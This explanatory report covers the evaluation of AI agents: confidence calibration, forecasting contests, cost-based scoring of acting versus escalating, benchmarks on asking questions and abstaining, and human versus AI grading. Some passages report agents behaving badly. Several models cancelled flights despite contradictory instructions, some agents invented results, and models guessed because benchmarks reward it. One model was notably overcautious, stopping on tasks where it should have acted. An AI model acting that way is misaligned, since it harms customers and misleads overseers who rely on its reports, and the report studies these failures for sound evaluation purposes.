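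Asking for bugs reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, at about twice the cost. For the GPT model, it lowered confidence equally on good and bad work. Statistically correcting the original estimates reduced the error to 0.01 without asking for bugs. But with an AUROC of 0.58, such a correction mostly moves every estimate towards 35%, so the result is close to the constant agent.

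Agreement between models did not make their predictions reliable. Before starting the tasks, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of them, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Li and colleagues got much better results with research questions. They ran five open models eight times on each of 646 questions, taken from two tests of hard web searches and from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The agents stated their confidence at every step. The average AUROC was 0.85 at the final step, but no higher than 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 at 90% of the way. Agents often changed direction, on average 8.5 times per attempt on one of the search tests, and their earlier confidence referred to searches they later abandoned.

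The two studies differ in the kind of evidence an agent has when it finishes. A research agent has good reason to be confident if it has found a headmaster who matches every clue, but not if it has found nobody. A coding agent can't see the hidden tests, some of which are faulty. The refund agent probably falls in between, because it can confirm that a payment went through but can't check whether a supervisor would read "a reasonable time" the same way.

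Training can improve an agent's confidence estimates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a reward that included the Brier score of its confidence at each step. On recorded attempts in three simulated environments, AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. When the agent acted live in one of these environments, calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

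Some of that gain is less impressive than it looks, because long attempts tend to fail, and a formula using only the step number and output length did as well as or better than the trained model in two of the three environments. Hathidara therefore also compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. The agent had mainly learned which tasks it would fail, and was much weaker at telling a good attempt from a bad one. That would still let the retailer identify the kinds of request that need a person, but not catch an occasional mistake on an easy one.

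### Does calibration survive a change in conditions?

Whether an agent stays calibrated under distribution shift depends on what changes. If the refund agent reports 88.5% confidence on every request, matching its overall success rate in the retailer's test, it is perfectly calibrated on that test. When the online form removes many of the simple requests, its success rate drops to 76.5%, so the agent is 12 points overconfident.

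If the agent instead states its success rate for each type of request (95% for simple, 70% for disputed and 40% for unclear ones), it stays calibrated, because only the mix has changed. But the new policy on damage claims cuts its success on disputed requests to 50%, while it still states 70%. Distinguishing well between types of request can therefore protect calibration from a changed mix of cases, but not from concept drift.

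Most of the experimental evidence comes from models answering questions rather than from agents. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which calibration got worse under distribution shift even where accuracy partly held up. How much worse it gets varies with the method. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) adjusted confidence scores on maths problems in one language and tested them in another. The calibration error was 0.08 for a method based on agreement between answers and 0.14 for the model's own word probabilities. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state their confidence on maths problems, and the improvement carried over to science and trivia questions, though calibration there was still imperfect.

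Recalibrating on new data can fix confidence that is uniformly too high, provided the agent still tends to be more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) found an AUROC of about 0.5 on biomedical questions much harder than those used for calibration. Confidence there distinguished correct answers from wrong ones about as well as chance, which recalibration can't fix.

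Replacing the agent's model is also a distribution shift. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) examines a program that reads the first part of a coding agent's log and predicts the outcome. Cao used 4,989 attempts by ten models on SWE-bench Verified and tested the program on models whose logs it had not trained on. There was no general breakdown in calibration, but two errors persisted through every check. Predictions of success for GPT-5 mini were about 14 points too high, and predictions of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 were about 11 points too high. Tests on a second benchmark didn't confirm either error. Still, a retailer that changes its model should measure calibration again before relying on the old confidence scores.

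### Questions that nobody can answer yet

Forecasting contests avoid two problems that affect benchmarks. No model can have memorised the answer to a question about next month, and the answer key doesn't exist until the event happens. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, runs a series of such contests called FutureEval, in which AI systems ("bots") and people give probabilities for the same events.

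In the spring 2026 round, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. It combined the professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another, choosing the bots by their results on the other questions. On yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of one team's probability for the actual outcome divided by the other team's. A gap of 20 points means one team typically gave the actual outcome about 1.22 times the probability that the other gave it.

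In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus found the professionals ahead by 20.03 points. By spring 2026 their lead was down to 1.25 points, and in the summer round it was 0.26 points per question, as Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The summer result is a statistical tie, with a p-value of 0.935. Those figures imply a margin of error of about six points either way, so either side could still have a modest lead, but a gap of 20 points does not fit the data.

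The professionals did better individually, taking the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring. Adding more bots to the team didn't help. A team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12.08 points because the weaker bots lowered its score.

Other contests have had similar results. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds that AI models probably forecast as well as superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that contest questions are short-term, and says that AI models haven't matched superforecasters in the firm's own work for clients. Good Judgment sells superforecasters'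 predictions and admits that its sample is small, but its point about short-term questions is fair.

The retailer can use the same method. When a customer reports a missing parcel, the refund agent could record the probability that the courier's investigation will confirm the loss. The result won't be known for a few weeks, so it can't have leaked into the test.

### A good forecast is not yet a good action

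Forecasting contests show that AI systems can put sensible probabilities on uncertain events, which is useful in any job that requires judging what probably happened or will happen. They don't show whether an agent can judge its own work, because the questions are only about events in the outside world. The best bots are also elaborate, some combining several models with news searches, so a single model inside a shop's scaffold may do worse.

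An agent also has to act on its forecast. Stair AI (2026) had 56 agents bet on football's World Cup and logged their reasoning. The company reports in a press release that 24% of the bets went against the outcome the agent's own reasoning favoured most, and that 68% of the agents would have made more money with the same forecasts if they had sized their bets to match their stated probabilities. Stair AI sells software for auditing agents, so it has a commercial interest in these figures, but the test is a good one because it separates bad forecasts from bad decisions.

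A more careful experiment found a similar gap. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on GPT-5.5 on 64 command-line tasks that couldn't properly be completed, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 tasks (84.4%), but it also stopped in the required way, gave the right reason and avoided inventing a result in only 26 (40.6%). Some of the gap reflects how strict those requirements were rather than reckless behaviour. Even so, a retailer that checked only whether the refund agent had noticed a problem would have greatly overestimated how often it responded properly.

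## Scoring the choice to act, ask or hand over

An agent that doubts its own answer can act anyway, ask a question or escalate. Accuracy is a poor measure of these choices because it counts every error the same, although wrongly refunding a $900 laptop costs the shop far more than wrongly refunding a $15 phone case. It also usually counts an escalation as a failure, so an agent that escalates a request it can't judge gets the same score as one that guesses wrong. Scoring each outcome by its consequences avoids both problems.

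### When acting is worth the risk

Suppose a wrong decision costs the retailer C and an escalation costs E in staff time. If the agent's chance of being right is p, acting costs (1 − p)C on average, and escalating costs E whatever p is. Acting is therefore cheaper when

(1 − p)C < E, which means p > 1 − E/C

If a wrong refund costs $100 and handing over the request costs $5, the agent should act only when its chance of being right exceeds 95%. If a wrong refund costs $20, the threshold falls to 75%. The rule needs calibrated confidence, because under the 95% threshold an agent that reports 96% confidence but is right 85% of the time will act on requests it should hand over.

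The formula also assumes that staff never make mistakes. If they get a share h of the escalated requests wrong, the threshold becomes 1 − h − E/C. If staff get 3% wrong and the cost is $100, the threshold drops from 95% to 92%. The retailer should measure h on escalated requests, which are probably harder than average.

Asking the customer is often cheaper than acting or escalating. Suppose an agent is 70% sure about a damage claim, so acting would cost $30 on average, while escalating would cost $5. Asking for a photo costs $1 in delay and annoyance. The photo has an 80% chance of making the agent 99% sure, which lowers the average cost of acting to $1. Otherwise, the agent escalates. The expected cost of asking is therefore $1 + 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $5 = $2.80.

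### Two agents and 1,000 requests

Agent A acts on all 1,000 requests and makes 80 errors at $100 each, for a total of $8,000. Agent B escalates 150 requests at $5 each and makes 20 errors on the other 850, for a total of $2,750. If escalation counts as failure, A has an accuracy of 92% and B has 83%, so A scores higher even though it costs almost three times as much. B's escalations cost $750 and it makes 60 fewer errors than A, so B is cheaper whenever an error costs more than $12.50.

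If errors were counted only among the requests an agent handles itself, an agent could get a perfect score by deciding one easy request correctly and escalating the other 999. B would come out ahead on this measure, with an error rate of 2.4% to A's 8%.

A risk–coverage curve relates coverage, the share of requests the agent decides itself, to risk, its error rate on those requests. The evaluator sorts the requests by the agent's confidence, from highest to lowest, then lowers the confidence threshold one request at a time and plots the risk at each level of coverage. If confidence doesn't predict whether the agent is right, the curve is roughly flat. If it does, risk starts low and climbs as the agent takes on requests it is less sure about.

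Suppose A and B are really one agent at two thresholds, and the retailer also tries some stricter ones:

| Escalated | Coverage | Errors | Risk | Accuracy | Cost at $100 per error | Cost at $20 per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80 | 8.0% | 92.0% | $8,000 | $1,600 |
| 150 | 85% | 20 | 2.4% | 83.0% | $2,750 | $1,150 |
| 300 | 70% | 8 | 1.1% | 69.2% | $2,300 | $1,660 |
| 500 | 50% | 4 | 0.8% | 49.6% | $2,900 | $2,580 |
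| 1,000 | 0% | 0 | – | 0% | $5,000 | $5,000 |

Of these options, escalating 300 requests is cheapest if each error costs $100, and escalating 150 is cheapest if each error costs $20. Choosing the option with the highest accuracy would mean never escalating, whatever an error costs.

The curve reflects discrimination but not calibration, so the evaluator also has to check where on the curve the agent operates when it makes its own decisions. The low-risk end is unreliable in small tests because it depends on very few errors. A rate of eight errors in 1,000 requests would produce only one or two in the retailer's test of 200.

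### Why ordinary marking rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual marking scheme encourages models to guess when they are unsure. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Even a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, including SWE-bench, mark this way.

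They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. "I don't know" still earns zero. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p > t. The deduction is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 9 points at 90% and 19 points at 95%. (For 75% the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.)

This is the retailer's cost rule in different units. Compared with escalating, a right decision saves $5 and a wrong one costs $95 more, which is 19 times as much. Agent A scores 920 − 80 × 19 = −600 and Agent B scores 830 − 20 × 19 = 450. An agent that escalates everything scores zero. Each point is worth $5, so B's lead of 1,050 points equals the $5,250 difference in cost.

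Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold because a hidden penalty makes the ranking arbitrary. Models that guess more often rank higher if the penalty is small and lower if it is large. With a stated threshold, the evaluator can ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model declines more often as the penalty rises. This gives several points on a risk–coverage curve without asking the model for a confidence figure.

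The argument shows what the marking rewards, but it doesn't measure how much of models' guessing comes from benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme treats all errors as equally serious. It also gives no credit for asking a useful question.

### Do agents ask when something is missing?

Researchers test whether an agent asks for help when it needs to by removing information from a task and giving the agent someone to ask. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, cutting details such as error messages. Each agent received either a full report or a shortened one, and could question a simulated user who had the full version. A question counted as missed if the agent asked nothing about a shortened report, and as needless if it asked about a full one. The table compares a neutral prompt with one that described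 questions as critical to success.

| Model | Missed, neutral | Needless, neutral | Missed, urged to ask | Needless, urged to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

When urged to ask, Llama asked questions almost every time and Qwen never did, yet each was right about half the time on whether a question was needed, so a single accuracy figure would hide the difference. Encouragement led Claude Sonnet 4 to ask fewer unnecessary questions and miss fewer necessary ones, but it made DeepSeek-v2 ask less. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, also found prompting insufficient, because their models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the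 missing fact.

These models are old. The shortened reports also look very different from the full ones, so gaps in real reports may be harder to notice. SWE-bench Verified is contaminated, and Qwen seems to have filled some gaps with memorized details.

How often an agent asks depends heavily on the set-up. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed information from simulated office tasks and found that GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 87% of attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) drew its tasks from the same collection and found rates of 52%, 23% and 0%. The models rank in the same order, but the rates differ too much for a retailer to rely on a published one. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also asked their first question, on average, 43% and 50% of the way through the work, by which time a refund agent may already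 have paid the customer.

### How much a question is worth

*LHAW* contains 285 tasks from three benchmarks, each altered so that information is missing. Pu and colleagues ran agents on each altered task several times to see whether the missing information mattered. On some tasks every attempt failed, on some the results varied, and on others the agents reliably worked out the missing information themselves.

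Claude Opus 4.5 solved each of 100 tool-use tasks at least once in three attempts before any information was removed. With information missing, it solved 47% of them, rising to 78% when it could ask a simulated user. GPT-5.2 gained about as much from being able to ask, going from 42% to 74%, but it asked in 97% of attempts, compared with 73% for Opus. In 20 of the 100 tasks, the agents could infer what was missing. GPT-5.2 must have asked in at least 85% of its attempts at those 20 tasks, even if all its attempts without a question were among them.

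An AI judge then reviewed the attempts that contained questions. It found that GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% of its attempts in this group and too little in 21%, while Gemini 3 Flash asked too much in 8% and too little in 31%. The figures for asking too little understate the problem because they leave out attempts in which the agent asked nothing.

Pu and colleagues also varied how the prompt described the user's time, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same tool-use tasks. The gain is how much average progress through the task rose compared with having nobody to ask.

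| Description of the user | Questions in 300 attempts | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Sitting and waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

The 62 extra questions between the first two rows added 6.6 points, and the next 80 added only 2.3. So the agent asked fewer questions when told that interruptions were a greater burden, and the questions it dropped first added fewer points on average. Which row is best depends on how much a minute of the user's time is worth, which *LHAW* leaves to future work.

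Asking questions can also improve decisions that have no single right answer. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) wrote 30 business scenarios, each with three ambiguities, such as an undefined goal of "broad market adoption". Management experts answered a model's questions about them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro made a decision with and without the answers. An AI judge rated how well the decisions respected the task's constraints, giving 3.15 out of 5 without the answers and 4.53 with them. Some of this improvement is unsurprising because the clarified tasks spelled out the constraints.

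The rating for how practical the advice was did not change, so a manager can't tell from a practical-looking plan whether the model guessed at the goal. The study can't show whether models ask questions without being told to, or whether they ask too many, because the instructions required them to name exactly three ambiguities in every task.

### Gaps that appear during the work

An agent may not discover that a request is incomplete or contradictory until it starts work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 software and database tasks built around gaps of this kind. Annotators removed, blurred or contradicted three to five essential facts in each task. For example, one database question asks about "quick pit stops" without giving a time limit. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database,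 but only 11% when it had to ask its questions from the task description alone.

An AI model plays the human colleague and answers only questions that target one of the planted gaps. The score, Ask-F1, combines precision, the share of questions that hit a gap, with recall, the share of gaps the agent resolved:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores 14.5%. The table restates the published figures as errors.

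| Model | Gaps missed, database | Needless questions, database | Gaps missed, software | Needless questions, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 44.7% | 76.5% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.3% | 45.7% | 73.0% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 64.4% | 63.8% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.8% | 45.7% | 65.4% | 73.7% |

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks at least once in three attempts when it had all the facts, and 39.3% when it had to ask for them. The drop is steep because one unresolved gap in the facts is enough to fail a task. An agent with a 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps resolves all four about 14% of the time.

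Newer models do much better. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.7 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.3, apparently on the same at-least-once measure. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3 on the leaderboard but scored about 24% across both kinds of task in the original study, so the test conditions may have changed. The improvement is large even when measured from 38.3. An agent can pass only by resolving every gap, so the best models must now leave out far fewer necessary questions. The leaderboard gives only one score per model, so it doesn't show how many needless questions each model asks.

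Training probably explains some of the progress. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a small open model for each question that asked about missing information and penalised it for each one that didn't. Its questions and success rate improved, and training on database tasks also helped with software tasks.

Ask-F1 discourages endless questions, but it doesn't account for the costs of questions and wrong results. Suppose a task has five gaps. One agent asks ten questions and resolves all five, for an Ask-F1 of 67%. Another asks three questions and resolves three gaps, which scores 75% even though it is bound to fail the task. If each question costs $1 and a wrong result costs $100, the first agent costs $10 and the second costs $103, despite its higher score. For the refund agent, the retailer should count missed and needless questions separately and assign a cost to each.

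### Stopping before the damage is done

Sometimes the agent should stop altogether, because a tool is broken or the records conflict. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair are identical except for one change, which means the agent should act in one and refuse or ask in the other. A program checks whether the agent took the critical action, and an AI judge checks what the agent told the user.

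On average, 17 models passed 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should stop. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed both tasks in 59.5% of pairs. Some failures were harmless, such as halting without telling the user why. In others, the agent acted before noticing the problem. For example, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

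The agents were no more careful when more was at stake. They stopped correctly in 58.5% of tasks that involved changing something and in 61.8% of tasks that only called for a report. An agent following the cost rule would be more cautious about changes, since they are often hard to undo. The retailer therefore can't assume its agent will be more careful with larger refunds, and should set stricter thresholds for them in the scaffold.

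### Who sets the costs

Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical for a general benchmark to base its penalties on real harm, because the harm depends on the application and the users. But a shop can look up its average loss on a wrong refund and time its staff. These costs can vary with the value of the order, unlike the fixed severity scores that some safety tests use.

The retailer doesn't bear all the costs, though. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs it $10 in lost business and costs the customer $80. If the retailer counted only its own loss, it would let the agent refuse whenever the agent was more than 50% sure. Including the customer's loss raises the threshold to 1 − 5/90, or about 94%. Whoever sets the costs decides whose losses matter, so the retailer shouldn't leave this to the team that built the agent. Customers have no say unless the retailer gives them one, for example by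 having its complaints staff help set the figures.

The costs are also estimates, so it helps to report the point at which the decision would change. The retailer may not know whether an error costs $60 or $100, but B is cheaper than A at both. As with minimum reliability scores, the retailer should set the costs before anyone sees the results.

### Can an agent win by escalating too much?

The price of an escalation should rise with the number of escalations. A common objection to cost-based scoring is that an agent can do well by handing over everything difficult, and the example partly supports this. Escalating all 1,000 requests costs $5,000, less than Agent A's $8,000. If the prices are right, the ranking is right too, because A makes too many expensive errors to work alone. But $5 per escalation may well be too low at that volume. A team that can absorb 150 extra requests may need new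 staff to handle 1,000, or may start approving them without reading them.

The retailer can also compare each agent with the cheaper of two trivial policies, always acting and always escalating. Agent B costs 45% less than escalating everything, while A costs 60% more. To check B's escalations, the retailer can have it record the decision it would have made on each escalated request. If A's errors are a guide, B would have got 60 of its 150 escalated requests wrong and 90 right. Escalating those 90 needlessly cost $450, far less than the $6,000 in errors avoided on the other 60.

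Paired tasks are another way to prevent an agent from scoring well by always making the same choice. In *AgentAbstain*, an agent that always stops or always acts scores zero, and one that acts at random can score at most 25%. Gaia2's ambiguity tasks call for a question, so an evaluator who used only those tasks would have no such protection against an agent that always asks.

Even a paired test can favour excessive caution, because half of its tasks call for stopping and real work rarely calls for it that often. Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4% of pairs right, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but was much more cautious. It passed 76.5% of the tasks where it should act and 79.0% of those where it should stop, compared with 90.5% and 65.4% for Gemini. If every failure to stop costs $100 and every failure to act costs $5, Opus is cheaper only when more than about 5% of requests call for stopping.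 This estimate is rough, since some failures to stop did no harm and some failures to act were attempts that went wrong. A count of how often live requests need a person may matter more to the retailer's choice of agent than another point on the benchmark.

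## Grading by people, and by AI judges in their place

Penalizing errors helps only if somebody can tell which decisions were errors. A program can check whether the refund agent paid the right amount, but not whether it was fair to refuse a customer whose photo of the damage is blurred. For decisions like that, the evaluator needs verdicts from people, or from an AI judge (an AI model that grades another's work) whose verdicts match theirs closely enough.

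### Who judges, and what they see

The judges should be the people whose judgement the agent is meant to match, or people who know well how they judge. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of open-source projects to review code written for those projects, because maintainers decide which code is accepted. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) trained evaluators to grade freelance projects as a reasonable client would. The retailer could use the supervisors who handle appeals. The team that built the agent shouldn't grade it, since they know what it was trying to do and want it to do well.

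Judges need the information the agent had when it decided, and nothing that emerged later. A supervisor who knows that the courier later found the parcel on the customer's porch will be too hard on an agent that approved the refund. Judges should see the agent's decision only if the test measures what staff would accept rather than what they would choose.

The form of the verdict matters too. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but found that work could satisfy the checklist and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design, so they switched to one overall verdict with a written reason. An overall verdict can account for faults that nobody thought to list, but it makes it harder to see why two judges differ. METR asked its maintainers to either accept a change or send it back with the main reason.

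### Blinding and the number of judges

METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written a change. It also sent the changes out in rounds, so that nobody saw two solutions to the same problem together. The blinding may have failed for the human changes, because they were already part of the projects and a maintainer might recognise them. On the Remote Labor Index, the human professional's work always serves as the reference, so evaluators can tell which work is the AI's, and a prejudice for or against AI could affect the score. The retailer can mix in decisions by its own staff and remove signatures and response times.

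More judges per case make each verdict more reliable. If each judge is right on 80% of cases and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right on

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%

of cases, and a majority of five on 94.2%. The gain is smaller if the judges share a misreading of the policy, because they will then make the same mistakes.

With time for 300 reviews, the retailer could have 300 cases judged once or 100 cases judged three times. Covering more cases reduces sampling error but doesn't remove the bias that single verdicts introduce. Suppose the agent is right on 90% of requests. Single judges who are right 80% of the time would pass 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% of its decisions, and majorities of three would pass about 82%. A reasonable compromise is to get one verdict on most cases and three on a random subset, which at least shows how often the judges differ.

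### When the judges disagree

Mazeika and colleagues take the majority of three verdicts. With more judges and more than two possible grades, judges can tie. Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, had five experts grade ChatInvent, an agent that helps chemists at the drug company AstraZeneca. When grades tied, they took the lowest. This rule makes sense where an undeserved pass does more harm than an undeserved fail.

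It helps to find out why judges disagree before settling the matter by vote. Granqvist and colleagues showed the experts five of the 30 questions twice, and the experts gave the same grade both times in 82% of cases, so some disagreement comes from individual inconsistency. But on one criterion, whether the agent had stayed within its intended scope and used its abilities properly, one expert marked one of the 30 answers as falling short and another marked 13. The experts had evidently read the criterion differently. A majority vote would have hidden this, so it would be better to rewrite the criterion and grade again.

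Judges sometimes understand the criterion the same way and still disagree. For example, two supervisors would refuse the customer with the blurred photo and a third would pay. The retailer should record the split instead of choosing a single right answer, because an agent that agrees with the minority hasn't made the same sort of mistake as one that nobody agrees with.

### The noise ceiling

A noise ceiling is the score that human work or human raters reach under the same grading. If single judges are right 80% of the time, even a perfect agent would score only 80%, so the 74% in the earlier example is close to the ceiling. An evaluator can estimate this ceiling by grading human work the same way or by comparing the judges with one another.

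METR gave its maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged (adopted into their code). The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided each agent's acceptance rate by 68%, so an agent with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

The division treats all the human changes as good and assumes that maintainers never accept bad work. If they accept a share e of bad changes, the share of the agent's changes that are good is

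(acceptance rate − e) / (ceiling − e)

If e is 10%, the same agent's adjusted score drops from 50% to 24/58, or about 41%. The ceiling comes from only 47 changes, so its true value could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would put the agent's adjusted score between 43% and 63%. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

### What maintainers made of code that passed its tests

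METR's March 2026 study compared maintainers' verdicts with those of the automatic grader for SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark whose hidden tests have faults. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the tests. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

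The maintainers reviewed the changes much as they normally would, but without the automated checks that usually run on new code. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any. That made the review slightly more lenient than a real one.

On average, the agents scored 34.9 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader, or 24.2 points lower after adjustment for the noise ceiling. Together, these gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on roughly 57% of tasks and that the maintainers would have merged their work on about 23%, or a third after adjustment. If the true ceiling were as low as 54%, the adjusted gap would still be about 15 points.

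METR counted every change that failed the tests as one the maintainers would have rejected. To check this, it had the maintainers review 31 failed changes covering 27 tasks, and they found valid work on only one task. That is reassuring, but with so few tasks, the true share of tasks with valid work could be as high as 18%.

The maintainers' reasons for rejection ranged from poor style to breaking other code or not fixing the problem, and the mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes did not work. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would have failed the tests with earlier models failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

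Strictness about style doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. Maintainers also estimated how close each change was to being ready to merge. When METR counted anything more than 80% of the way there as a pass, about 85% of the human changes passed, but the agents' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

The evidence that the gap was growing is weak. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, so the difference could be due to chance. Among models that led the benchmark when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. For one of the three projects, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores.

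METR does not claim that the gap is a limit on what the agents can do, because each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would revise the code after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The study also covers only one benchmark and one scaffold, and its newest model is more than a year old.

### Newer agents on work that people grade

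The more recent Remote Labor Index contains 240 projects, including architecture, game development and data analysis, which took professionals a median of 11.5 hours. An agent succeeds on a project if evaluators decide that its work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or about six. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

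With about 240 projects, the margin of error on 41.3% is around six points either way, so chance can't explain the rise. The rise is also a reason not to read METR's maintainer study as evidence that agents improve only at what a program can check.

It is less clear how close 41.3% is to human performance, because the index has no measured noise ceiling, which here would be the score of a second professional as good as the first. If evaluators had no bias towards the first professional's work (the reference), the second would match or beat it between 50% of the time (if there were no ties) and 100% (if every project were a tie). A score of 100% is therefore probably the wrong target.

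The evaluators' reliability is also uncertain now that agents succeed more often. Mazeika and colleagues reported 94.4% agreement between evaluators in 2025, when agents failed nearly all the projects. But two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. The index also leaves out projects that require talking to the client, so a high score doesn't show that an agent would ask the right questions.

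METR's newer work is more mixed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that the capabilities models need for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is directly relevant to using them to score other models' work.

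### Comparing an AI judge fairly with people

Evaluators use AI judges mainly to save time. Human graders need about 137 hours to grade one agent on the Remote Labor Index, at 11.4 minutes per verdict and three verdicts on each of 240 projects. Before relying on an AI judge, an evaluator has to compare it with people, and the usual comparison makes the judge look better than it is.

Suppose three supervisors and an AI judge each reach the right verdict on 80% of refund decisions, with independent mistakes. Any two supervisors agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. But the majority of the three is right on 89.6%, so the judge agrees with the majority on 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104, or about 74%. The judge appears to be six points better than the supervisors, although it is only as accurate as each of them, because it is compared with a majority vote that cancels some of their individual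 mistakes.

Averaging scores has the same effect. If r is the judge's correlation with one rater and q is the correlation between two raters, then the judge's correlation with the average of k similar raters is

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)q))

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that fit this formula. On one criterion, AI judges correlated at 0.418 with individual raters, and raters correlated at 0.474 with one another. For the judges' correlation with the average of three raters, the formula gives 0.418 × √(3 / 1.948) = 0.519, which matches the measured value. Comparing 0.519 with 0.474 makes the judges look better than people, but 0.474 measures agreement with a single rater, so the fair comparison is with the judges' 0.418, which is lower.

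The remedy is to measure the judge and the person against the same target. Mukherjee and colleagues hold out one rater, then score both that rater and the judge against the average of the other two. Comparing the judge with each person separately also works.

### Judges that agree with one another

Mukherjee and colleagues tested 42 AI judges (15 models and 27 adapted versions) on answers in Indian languages. The clearest comparison uses five of the models and 1,182 answers that three people each rated. The figures are correlations, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

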